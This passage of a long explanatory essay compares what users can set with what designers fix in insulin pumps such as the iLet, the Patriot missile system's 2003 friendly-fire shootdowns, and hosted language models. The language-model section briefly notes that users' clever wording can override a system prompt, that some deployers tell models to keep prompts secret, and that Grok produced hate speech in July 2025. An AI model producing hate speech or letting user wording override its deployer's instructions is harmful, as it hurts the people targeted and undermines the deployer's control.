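Leaving out settings also affects what happens when the sensor fails. Control-IQ and twiist go back to the basal rates that the user has programmed. The iLet has no programmed rates, so it uses what it has learned and prompts the user for finger-prick readings. After 72 hours without a sensor, it can no longer deliver insulin, and the user needs to take insulin another way until the sensor reconnects.

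### A user whose insulin lasts too long

Suppose a simple program is set to treat each dose as wearing off evenly over four hours, but one user's insulin lasts six. Two hours after a 4-unit meal dose, her glucose is 270 mg/dL. Each unit lowers it by 50, so she needs 3 active units to reach a target of 120. The program calculates that 2 units are still active and gives 1 more. In fact about 2.7 are still active, so her glucose will fall to about 87, ignoring any food she is still digesting.

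| What she changes | Glucose after this dose | Glucose overnight, with no earlier dose active |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 120 |
| Target from 120 to 130 | 97 | 130 |
| Target from 120 to 153 | 120 | 153 |
| Active insulin time from four hours to six | 120 | 120 |

Raising the target stops her glucose from falling too low after meals, but also keeps it too high all night, because the target applies all the time while the pump's error depends on how much insulin is still active. A separate target for the night would help, but her glucose would still end up too high or too low after meals of different sizes. An active insulin time setting, like the one on the MiniMed 780G, would let her directly correct the pump's assumption about how long insulin stays active.

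The iLet is more sophisticated than this program and may learn over several days to give her less insulin after meals. If it didn't reduce the dose enough, though, she could only move the glucose target by 10 mg/dL. Kidney failure, for example, slows the body's removal of insulin, and the iLet's manual warns people on dialysis not to use the pump because nobody has studied it in them.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck, Damiano and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in the main trial of the iLet. Two children had high glucose for long periods although the pump was giving them as much insulin as its algorithms allowed. A lower target could not help, since the pump was already at its maximum. The current cap of 3 units every five minutes would allow 36 units an hour, far more than a child normally needs, so the pumps had probably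 reached some other limit inside the program.

The children's families and doctors could see the problem from the sensor readings but could not correct it in the device, so the children received prescriptions for insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin, to use alongside the pump. The judge in the Loomis case, by contrast, had no sign that a particular score was wrong.

### The trial of the bionic pancreas

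Russell and colleagues randomly assigned 326 people at 16 American centres to the iLet or to standard care for 13 weeks. The standard-care group kept their usual method of taking insulin and used a glucose sensor. About 30 per cent of them already used an automated system, and 36 per cent injected their insulin.

The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. The target in American guidelines is below 7 per cent, which only about a fifth of patients achieve. Average glycated haemoglobin fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent with standard care. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6).

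The iLet group had 10 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person needed someone else's help, and the other group had 3. Allowing for the sizes of the groups, the rate was about 1.6 times as high with the iLet. With only 13 episodes, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real increase. Sensor data showed no significant difference in time spent at very low glucose levels.

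The iLet group also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, compared with 2 under standard care. Failures of the tubing that carries insulin into the body caused nearly all of these episodes, but investigators had to report such failures only in the iLet group. The sensors recorded prolonged high glucose less often with the iLet than with standard care. People using the iLet also made 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in the smaller comparison group, so part of the benefit may have come from extra attention. Beta Bionics supplied the devices and some of the funding, and two of the researchers were employees and shareholders.

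### The trial of open-source delivery

In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 97 children and adults to either a modified version of AndroidAPS with a standard OpenAPS algorithm or an insulin pump with a sensor but no automated delivery. Participants had already used a pump for at least six months. One of the researchers, Martin de Bock, told Medicine Matters that moving people straight from injections to an open-source system would have been too much at once.

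| | iLet trial | AndroidAPS trial |
|---|---|---|
| People using the system being tested | 219 | 44 |
| People in the comparison group | 107 | 53 |
| Length | 13 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, tested system | 51% before, 65% during | 61% before, 71% at the end |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, comparison group | 51% before, 54% during | 58% before, 55% at the end |
| Adjusted difference | 11 points, or 2.6 hours a day | 14 points, or about 3.4 hours a day |
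| Severe hypoglycaemia | 10 episodes against 3 | None in either group |
| Ketoacidosis | None in either group | None in either group |

The two trials did not compare the designs with each other, so a gain of 14 points with AndroidAPS and 11 with the iLet does not show that open-source delivery works better. AndroidAPS was compared only with pumps without automated delivery, while almost a third of the iLet's comparison group already had automated delivery. When Russell and colleagues left out participants who had used such systems before, the iLet's advantage in glycated haemoglobin rose from 0.5 to 0.6 points. The AndroidAPS participants also started with better control and had used pumps before, and the researchers measured their results over the last two weeks instead of the whole trial. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia among 44 people is reassuring, but the group is too small to reveal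 much about rare events.

Neither trial isolates the effect of settings. The two systems have different algorithms as well as different numbers of settings, so even a direct comparison would not separate the effects of each. To do that, researchers would have to give all participants the same algorithm and lock the settings for half of them.

### Later evidence

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis of four 13-week studies of adults and children, found a similar fall in glycated haemoglobin of 0.5 to 0.6 points. The studies appear to come from the same trial programme as the 2022 results and, if so, do not independently confirm them.

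*Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life* (Ventura, Messias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil. They spent an average of 78.5 per cent of the time in the target range, and their glycated haemoglobin had fallen from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent. People who choose to build a medical device are probably unusually motivated, so others might not do as well. The same problem affects a small comparison in *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (2022), in which 30 open-source users spent 78.5 per cent of the time in range, compared with 68.2 per cent for 38 users of the MiniMed 670G, an older commercial system. For its successor, the MiniMed 780G, the review *Closed-loop therapy* cites an average of 72 per cent across more than 100,000 users.

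### The case for few settings

A pump with fewer settings gives users fewer chances to enter a wrong number. Carbohydrate counting requires users to estimate the grams in each meal, and Russell and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates, along with unsuitable insulin regimens, can lead to poor blood sugar control. Users of the iLet cannot choose a bad basal rate, and their busy doctors do not have to work out the right one. This could make automated delivery available to people who find conventional pumps too difficult, or whose clinic has no specialist staff. In the trial, the iLet helped people with more and less education, including both those who had been injecting insulin and those who had used ordinary pumps.

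The spread of results supports this argument. In the iLet group, the standard deviation of time in range fell from 19 percentage points before the trial to 9 during it, while in the comparison group it fell only from 20 to 17. The people with the worst control gained most. Both findings are what we would expect from a system that largely removes differences in skill between users.

A fixed design is also easier to test. The iLet has three targets and allows up to two in a day, which gives nine combinations, ignoring the time of the change. A pump with five settings of ten values each has 100,000 combinations, and no trial could cover more than a few of them. Most of the iLet's doses depend on what it learns about the user, so two people of the same weight may soon receive very different amounts, but it learns by the same rules for both.

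### The case for more settings

People who already had good control gained less from the iLet, and some of them might do better with a system they could tune. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, which users can tune. Their average glycated haemoglobin was already 6.8 per cent, yet their time in range still rose from 67 to 73 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this gain came from Loop or its settings.

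In *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), the latter of whom also worked on the AndroidAPS trial, argue that people with diabetes do better when they can make decisions themselves instead of waiting for occasional appointments. A runner may want a target of 150 mg/dL for two hours, which the Omnipod 5 and MiniMed 780G offer as an exercise feature. An iLet user can set a target no higher than 130 mg/dL or pause insulin. Some people also prefer a pump they can adjust.

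Open-source systems can be the only ones available. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* (2026) reports that China had not approved any of the main commercial systems, so patients and hospitals there had to use do-it-yourself ones. But users then take on work that a manufacturer would otherwise do. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* (2022), the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient accidentally received an overdose of insulin. The American College of Physicians' *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) notes that because these systems lack FDA approval, patients depend on clinicians who are willing to learn about them.

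The two arguments partly concern different people. Someone who struggles with carbohydrate counting has little use for an active insulin time setting, but someone whose insulin lasts six hours may badly need one. A default with few settings and an advanced mode would serve both, but the maker would have to test the advanced mode and stop people from using it carelessly. A system with few settings does not have to be closed. The Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry lists a trial of the open-source system AndroidAPS in which users do not enter carbohydrates.

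### Testing the fixed part before sale

When users cannot correct a built-in assumption, someone else has to check it beforehand. In the United States, this is partly the FDA's job. In December 2019 the FDA created a category for programs that calculate insulin doses automatically and attached special controls, requirements that every such product must meet. A later product can enter the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Beta Bionics compared the iLet with Control-IQ, and the clearance summary lists their settings, targets and dose limits side by side.

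Beta Bionics first listed the hazards it could reasonably expect, such as an incompatible device sending commands to the pump, and matched each to a safeguard in the design. It then listed the tasks that users perform, the mistakes they might make and the harm each mistake could cause. People tried the iLet in simulated use, with the training and instructions that real users would get. The company also checked that the device records events and settings, and carried out or commissioned attempts to break into the software. The clinical evidence came from the 2022 trial, which had 440 participants, including a further group that used a faster-acting insulin.

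Beta Bionics tested the pump itself in the laboratory by pumping water onto a scale and comparing the weight with the dose requested. All 240 doses of 30 units came within 5 per cent of the requested amount. Doses of half a unit were less accurate, and in the original model about a third of them were off by more than 5 per cent.

Such testing can find faults that an individual user would never discover, but it has limits. The 219 people in the main iLet group together provided about 56 years of use. A fault that causes one serious injury in every 500 years of use would probably not have appeared, although it would injure about 200 people a year among 100,000 users. The tests also provide little evidence about people the trial did not include, so Beta Bionics warns against use by children under six and by people who are pregnant, on dialysis or critically ill. In a statement about Control-IQ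 quoted by MobiHealthNews, the FDA said that incorrect calculations "can still occur" even though the system had been assessed for reliability.

The manufacturer can still change the fixed part after sale. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a new version of the iLet's pump along with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make certain changes the regulator has agreed to in advance without applying again for each one. That clearance covers the pump, not the dosing software. A similar plan for the software would let Beta Bionics correct a bad assumption for every user much faster than another full review would, but users would still be able to change only the glucose target.

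## The Patriot missile system in 2003: operator settings and built-in classification rules

Patriot is an American air-defence system, built mainly by Raytheon, that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The crew of a Patriot battery can stop any launch, whereas an iLet user cannot change a dose the pump has calculated. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the software reported an enemy missile that was not there, and nobody stopped the launch.

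### From detection to launch

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how the system works in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object it tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The crew then add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement, which define when they may fire.

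In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

The computer also relies on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and an encrypted system called Mode 4 also existed. Enemy missiles do not reply, so the software counts the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

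| Part of the process | Built into the software | Open to the crew or their commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The flight profiles that count as each type of missile | No setting that the public reports describe |
| IFF | Silence counts as a sign of a hostile missile | Loading the current codes |
| Operating mode | What each mode does | Semi-automatic or automatic |
| Launchers | No launch from standby | Standby or ready |
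| A single engagement | The recommended target | Authorising, halting or aborting it |

The full official report on Patriot's performance is classified, so the table may leave out some settings. Changes to the software normally come from outside the battery. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, calls them "post-deployment builds". User tests of one such build ran from May 2012 to January 2013.

Hawley mainly criticizes the automatic mode for being almost all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence how the system selects and engages targets. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, but Patriot works in crowded airspace. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews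 began using it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for manual control.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

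The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The target was a Tornado aircraft. The Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board instantly.

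The classification criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them "very broad". The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It named the criteria as one of eight contributory factors.

Another factor was a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure. The equipment had passed a check before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for an aircraft without IFF. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

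The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery also had no access to the wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled every mode.

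The Board also found that a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing, which gave people time to check again before launching. On 2 April, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

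The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
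|---|---|---|
| Object on the screen | A real aircraft | A missile that did not exist |
| Software's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Main technical causes | Broad criteria and a silent IFF | Interference between radars |
| Last human step before launch | The crew decided to fire | The director ordered the launchers to ready |

Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the second accident. The standby setting was meant to give people more control, but it failed because the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. He could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board said he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an F/A-18.

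### Automatic operation and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information. Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, and this was poorly suited to the war.

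That design would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software had wrongly reported a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The rarity of real cases had the same effect on the sepsis alert.

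The task force nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine attempted interceptions succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. Hawley counts 11 engagements, including the two friendly aircraft, so about 82 per cent were against enemy missiles. None of the sepsis thresholds had precision close to that. The crews' trust in Patriot is easier to understand given that firing would usually have been right.

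But the 82 per cent leaves out false targets that nobody fired at. The AI Incident Database includes an eyewitness account of friendly aircraft appearing on Patriot screens as ballistic missiles, an error the system only sometimes corrected. None of the public reports gives the frequency of these errors.

Hawley blames "automation misuse", or unjustified reliance on a system. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, which EU law on high-risk AI now mentions by name. The Patriot crews were only partly to blame for this, because the Army had taught them to trust the system. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also reduced their training and put less experienced people in charge of the equipment.

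Better training might not have been enough. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley now doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. He was not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about the system's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the task force reached similar conclusions about trust and the lack of operator control.

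### Whether a veto gave the crew control

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have decided not to fire. The Ministry's summary does not say which mode the battery was in, but it describes the launch as the crew's decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had causal power, but they were not fully in control because they lacked the epistemic access to recognise that the classification was wrong.

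The IFF check could not give the crew that knowledge. The software had already used the lack of a reply as part of the evidence for its classification, so the check was not the independent second opinion it appeared to be.

The crew needed information from another source. A fuller picture of the airspace might have shown that a friendly aircraft was returning home. Knowing which missiles Iraq had, or being warned about the software, might have made the crew doubt the symbol. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The fault remained, and operator training did not cover it.

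More time would also have helped, but the crew had good reason not to wait. If the target had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and they had no way of knowing that a few more seconds would probably change the classification.

A veto is of little use if crews cannot tell which targets are friendly aircraft and which are missiles. If crews had tossed a coin to decide whether to stop each of the 11 engagements, they would, on average, have saved one of the two friendly aircraft but let through four or five of the nine ballistic missiles.

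In one incident, operators received that information just in time. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw operators in a command post staring at their screens when a Raytheon technician ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The operators could already hold fire, and the technician's warning gave them a reason to do so.

An earlier Patriot failure followed a similar pattern. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* explains that the system's timing became less accurate the longer the computer ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Crews could restart the computer, but would have had little reason to without knowing about the fault.

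### The case for blaming other causes

Many investigators of the accidents put more weight on equipment, training and communications than on the classification rules. According to the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board also listed IFF and poor information-sharing before Patriot's software.

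This argument is strong because a working IFF would have saved the Tornado even with the same broad criteria, and a connected battery would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. Criteria based only on Iraq's known missiles could also have missed an unfamiliar one, and Patriot's builders had to prepare for many possible enemies.

However, the IFF fault was so dangerous partly because Patriot's software was built to treat a missing reply as a sign of a threat, much as the bank's program assumed that an applicant with an empty income box earned little. The rule made sense, because a real anti-radiation missile would not reply either. But when a friendly aircraft's IFF failed, only its flight profile could keep it from being classified as hostile, and the criteria were broad enough that a friendly aircraft's profile could match them.

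Sources also disagree about how much experience would have helped. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule many of the classifications. It blames a development process in which soldiers tested the system only when it was nearly finished and expensive to change. Hawley says an insect could change the settings on one early Patriot interface by landing on it, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway.

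These explanations are compatible. Better IFF and communications would have given the crew the information they lacked, and better software would have made them less likely to need to overrule the system. The investigators had much more time than the crew. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that the British inquiry took 12 months, partly because the investigators were waiting for a study of the IFF and for American technical data in a usable format.

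### Changes to Patriot after 2003

After the second accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission. No more of them came during that phase of the war, so the rule wasn't tested against them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

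The British changes focused on the aircraft. The Board called for more research into the Tornado's IFF and better coordination of airspace. The senior officer who reviewed its report also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. With the warning, a crew would know when to follow the procedure for flying without IFF.

According to *Machine Failing*, the US Army upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. Hawley says it also increased oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

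Some improvements took much longer. The Defense Science Board called for better displays in 2005, but Defense News later described a planned redesign as the display's first new look in decades. Behrens, an Army air-defence officer, writes that the American armed services still struggle to make their air-defence systems work together.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It also requires realistic testing, and training and procedures for each system. These rules address several of the problems found in 2003, but the phrase about human judgment does not specify how much an operator needs to know. Hawley found a similar weakness in an older requirement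 for "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what safeguards would apply if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement.

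Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. This matters for Patriot because changing a setting can let a semi-automatic battery fire by itself. In April 2003, the tactical director lost track of which mode his batteries were in.

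A US Senate proposal is more specific about what operators should have. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require a way to intervene or stop a system, "adequate monitoring data" for its operators, and records of how it selects targets. The first requirement would give operators the power to affect what the system does, and the second could give them the knowledge to use that power. The records would mainly help investigators afterwards. Much would depend on what monitoring data counts as adequate. The Patriot crew in the Tornado incident had a screen full of data, but it did not show how broad the classification criteria were.

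Monitoring also has to continue after a weapon enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage continuous monitoring after deployment, but three did not know whether anyone would do it.

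## Language models: what businesses and users can set, and what training fixes

When a business builds a product on a language model, its control over the model depends on how the developer trained the model to respond to instructions. The business can write instructions in ordinary English, on any subject and at almost any length, which appears to give it far more control than a Patriot crew had with two modes and a few switches, but writing more instructions does not change that training.

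A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one and repeats. Training first fits the learned weights to a huge amount of text. A second stage, post-training, adjusts them so the model behaves like a helpful assistant. Most businesses use a hosted model, which runs on the builder's or a cloud company's computers. Suppose the bank from the loan example uses one for a chat assistant on its website.

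### Layers of control

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can see it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The builder | The builder; others get a summary | How the assistant answers by default |
| Behaviour rules | The builder | Everyone, if the builder publishes them | Limits that the bank's instructions may not override |
| Safety filters | The builder | The builder; a deployer may see that one has blocked a request | No help with breaking into computers |
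| System prompt | The deployer | The deployer; usually not the user | "Answer only questions about our loans" |
| Request settings | The deployer, from the builder's list | The deployer | How much the model reasons before it answers |
| User's message | The user | The user, the deployer and often the builder | "Why did you refuse my loan?" |

When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that a system prompt outranks the user's messages, and that both outrank anything the model reads on a web page. If a system prompt forbids copyrighted material and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its published ranking a chain of command. Some of its rules "cannot be overridden by developers or users", while deployers can override others.

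In ordinary software, an access check either lets a clerk change a record or blocks the attempt. A language model receives all its instructions as text and has only learned in training to give some of them more weight, so a user's clever wording can sometimes override a bank's system prompt.

Published rules show deployers how the builder wanted a model to behave, but deployers still have to test whether it behaves that way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a statement of values called a constitution. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, post-training aims to make the assistant's behaviour match those values.

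Users know much less than deployers about the instructions a model has been given. Neumann and colleagues report that most companies keep their system prompts secret, and that some tell the model to refuse to reveal them. Secrecy can protect a company's methods and make it harder to get around safety rules, but users may mistake a deployer's instruction for a trait of the model. In the researchers' survey of 109 people, respondents overwhelmingly wanted to know more about these prompts.

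A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. On 9 July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, deleted a line telling its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line, and on 15 July it told the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That month Grok had produced hate speech, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the prompt. Outsiders could follow these edits only because xAI publishes the prompt for this one function of Grok.

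Deployers can control more than the prompt if they can fine-tune a model or download its weights. In fine-tuning, a deployer trains the model further on the deployer's own examples, much as hospitals retrain Epic's sepsis model. A deployer that does this in the EU may take on some of the builder's legal duties. Some builders also let people download a model's weights. A deployer can then run the model on its own computers without the builder's separate filters, see the score of every possible next token, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The original training data stay the same, and the habits the model learned from them remain unless the deployer trains them away.

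### What temperature and top-p do

Until recently, developers could usually adjust how a model chose among possible tokens. The score of token i, written z<sub>i</sub>, is called a logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A low temperature makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, and a high one evens out the probabilities.

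Suppose the bank's assistant is writing to a customer whose loan the bank refused. It has written "Your application was" and, to keep the example simple, only four words can come next.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| declined | 60% | 83% | 43% | 63% |
| refused | 25% | 14% | 28% | 26% |
| unsuccessful | 10% | 2% | 17% | 11% |
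| approved | 5% | 0.6% | 12% | 0% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. Top-p keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. The first two words add up to only 85 per cent, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps the third as well and removes "approved". Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely words.

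Either setting could therefore protect the bank from a serious mistake. But neither changes how the model ranks the possible words, just as the bank's threshold could not change how its applicants were ranked. If the model had given "approved" a probability of 60 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 would have raised it to 83 per cent.

### The removal of these settings

Anthropic withdrew these settings in stages. In autumn 2025, it told developers in its migration guide that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted temperature or top-p but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, returned an error if a request set either one, according to Kim's developer's guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, accepts only the default values for temperature, top-p and top-k.

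Anthropic's developer guide, *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, gives no reason for this, but it does explain a similar restriction. With Fable 5.1, developers can no longer force the model to use a particular tool, such as a database search, because a forced call would skip the model's reasoning and lower the quality of what it sends to the tool. Builders may also worry that unusual temperatures would disrupt long chains of reasoning, but that is a guess.

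OpenAI had restricted the same settings earlier. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it fixed temperature and top-p at 1. According to its December 2025 developer guide for GPT-5.2, developers could change them only with reasoning turned off.

A setting can also stop working without an error message. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many builders' models, a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that includes a temperature still succeeds, but the temperature has no effect. A developer who sets it to 0.2 hoping for steadier answers gets no warning. The temperature setting is therefore a good example of what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of the two fields for setting the reasoning effort of recent Claude models.

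### Reasoning effort

Effort is now the main request setting for Claude models. It controls how much a model reasons before and between its actions. Recent levels include low, medium, high, "xhigh" and max, and the default for Fable 5.1 is high. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts how that model's performance changes with effort.

A deployer who lowers effort just to save money can also change where answers come from. At low effort, Fable 5.1 searches for information less often than Fable 5 and relies more on memory. A customer who asks the bank's assistant about current interest rates could get an old figure. Anthropic recommends raising the effort for such questions or adding an instruction to check.

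Effort is also less precise than some of the settings it replaced. Developers could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens on older Claude models, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* explains that they can turn reasoning off on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but not on the Fable or Mythos models. Unlike a budget of 8,000 tokens, which means the same thing on any model, "high" effort depends on how the builder trained each model, so Anthropic advises deployers to adjust effort again when they move to Fable 5.1.

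Fable 5.1 also does not allow prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of an answer and the model continues from there. With prefilling, the bank could have started the answer with "Your application was declined." Now it has to ask for that wording in the prompt.

### Why counting prompts says little about control

The effort setting has only a handful of levels, but a deployer can write a practically unlimited number of system prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones vastly outnumber the 11 sets of approvals that the bank could produce by changing its threshold.

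Many of these prompts may have the same effect, like the sliders on the loan model. Counting the outputs a deployer can get doesn't help much either, because a deployer can get almost any harmless sentence by writing it out and telling the model to repeat it. The bank needs an instruction that also works for questions its staff have not thought of. Whether such an instruction exists depends on the learned weights, and the bank can find out only by testing instructions.

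The effect of rewording an instruction is also harder to predict than the effect of changing a threshold. A loan officer knows that raising the threshold will never lead to more approvals, but nobody can be as sure what will happen if the bank changes a language model's instruction from "answer only questions about our loans" to "focus on our loans".

### When training prevails over the prompt

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models with downloadable weights follow system prompts. In one test, they told each model to answer school mathematics problems as a student who was good at mathematics, and then as one who struggled. A model that followed the instructions would do much worse as the struggling student.

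| Model | Correct as a strong student | Correct as a weak student | Correct as a weak student, prompt amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 43% | 12.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89% | 19% | 10.5% |

Changing the role lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's score by 1.5 percentage points and Olmo-3.1-32B's by 70. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models. Size does not explain it, because the largest Qwen model is about as big as Olmo and its score hardly changed. A company that wanted to simulate a believable struggling pupil for teacher training could do so with a simple prompt to Olmo, but not with any of the Qwen models.

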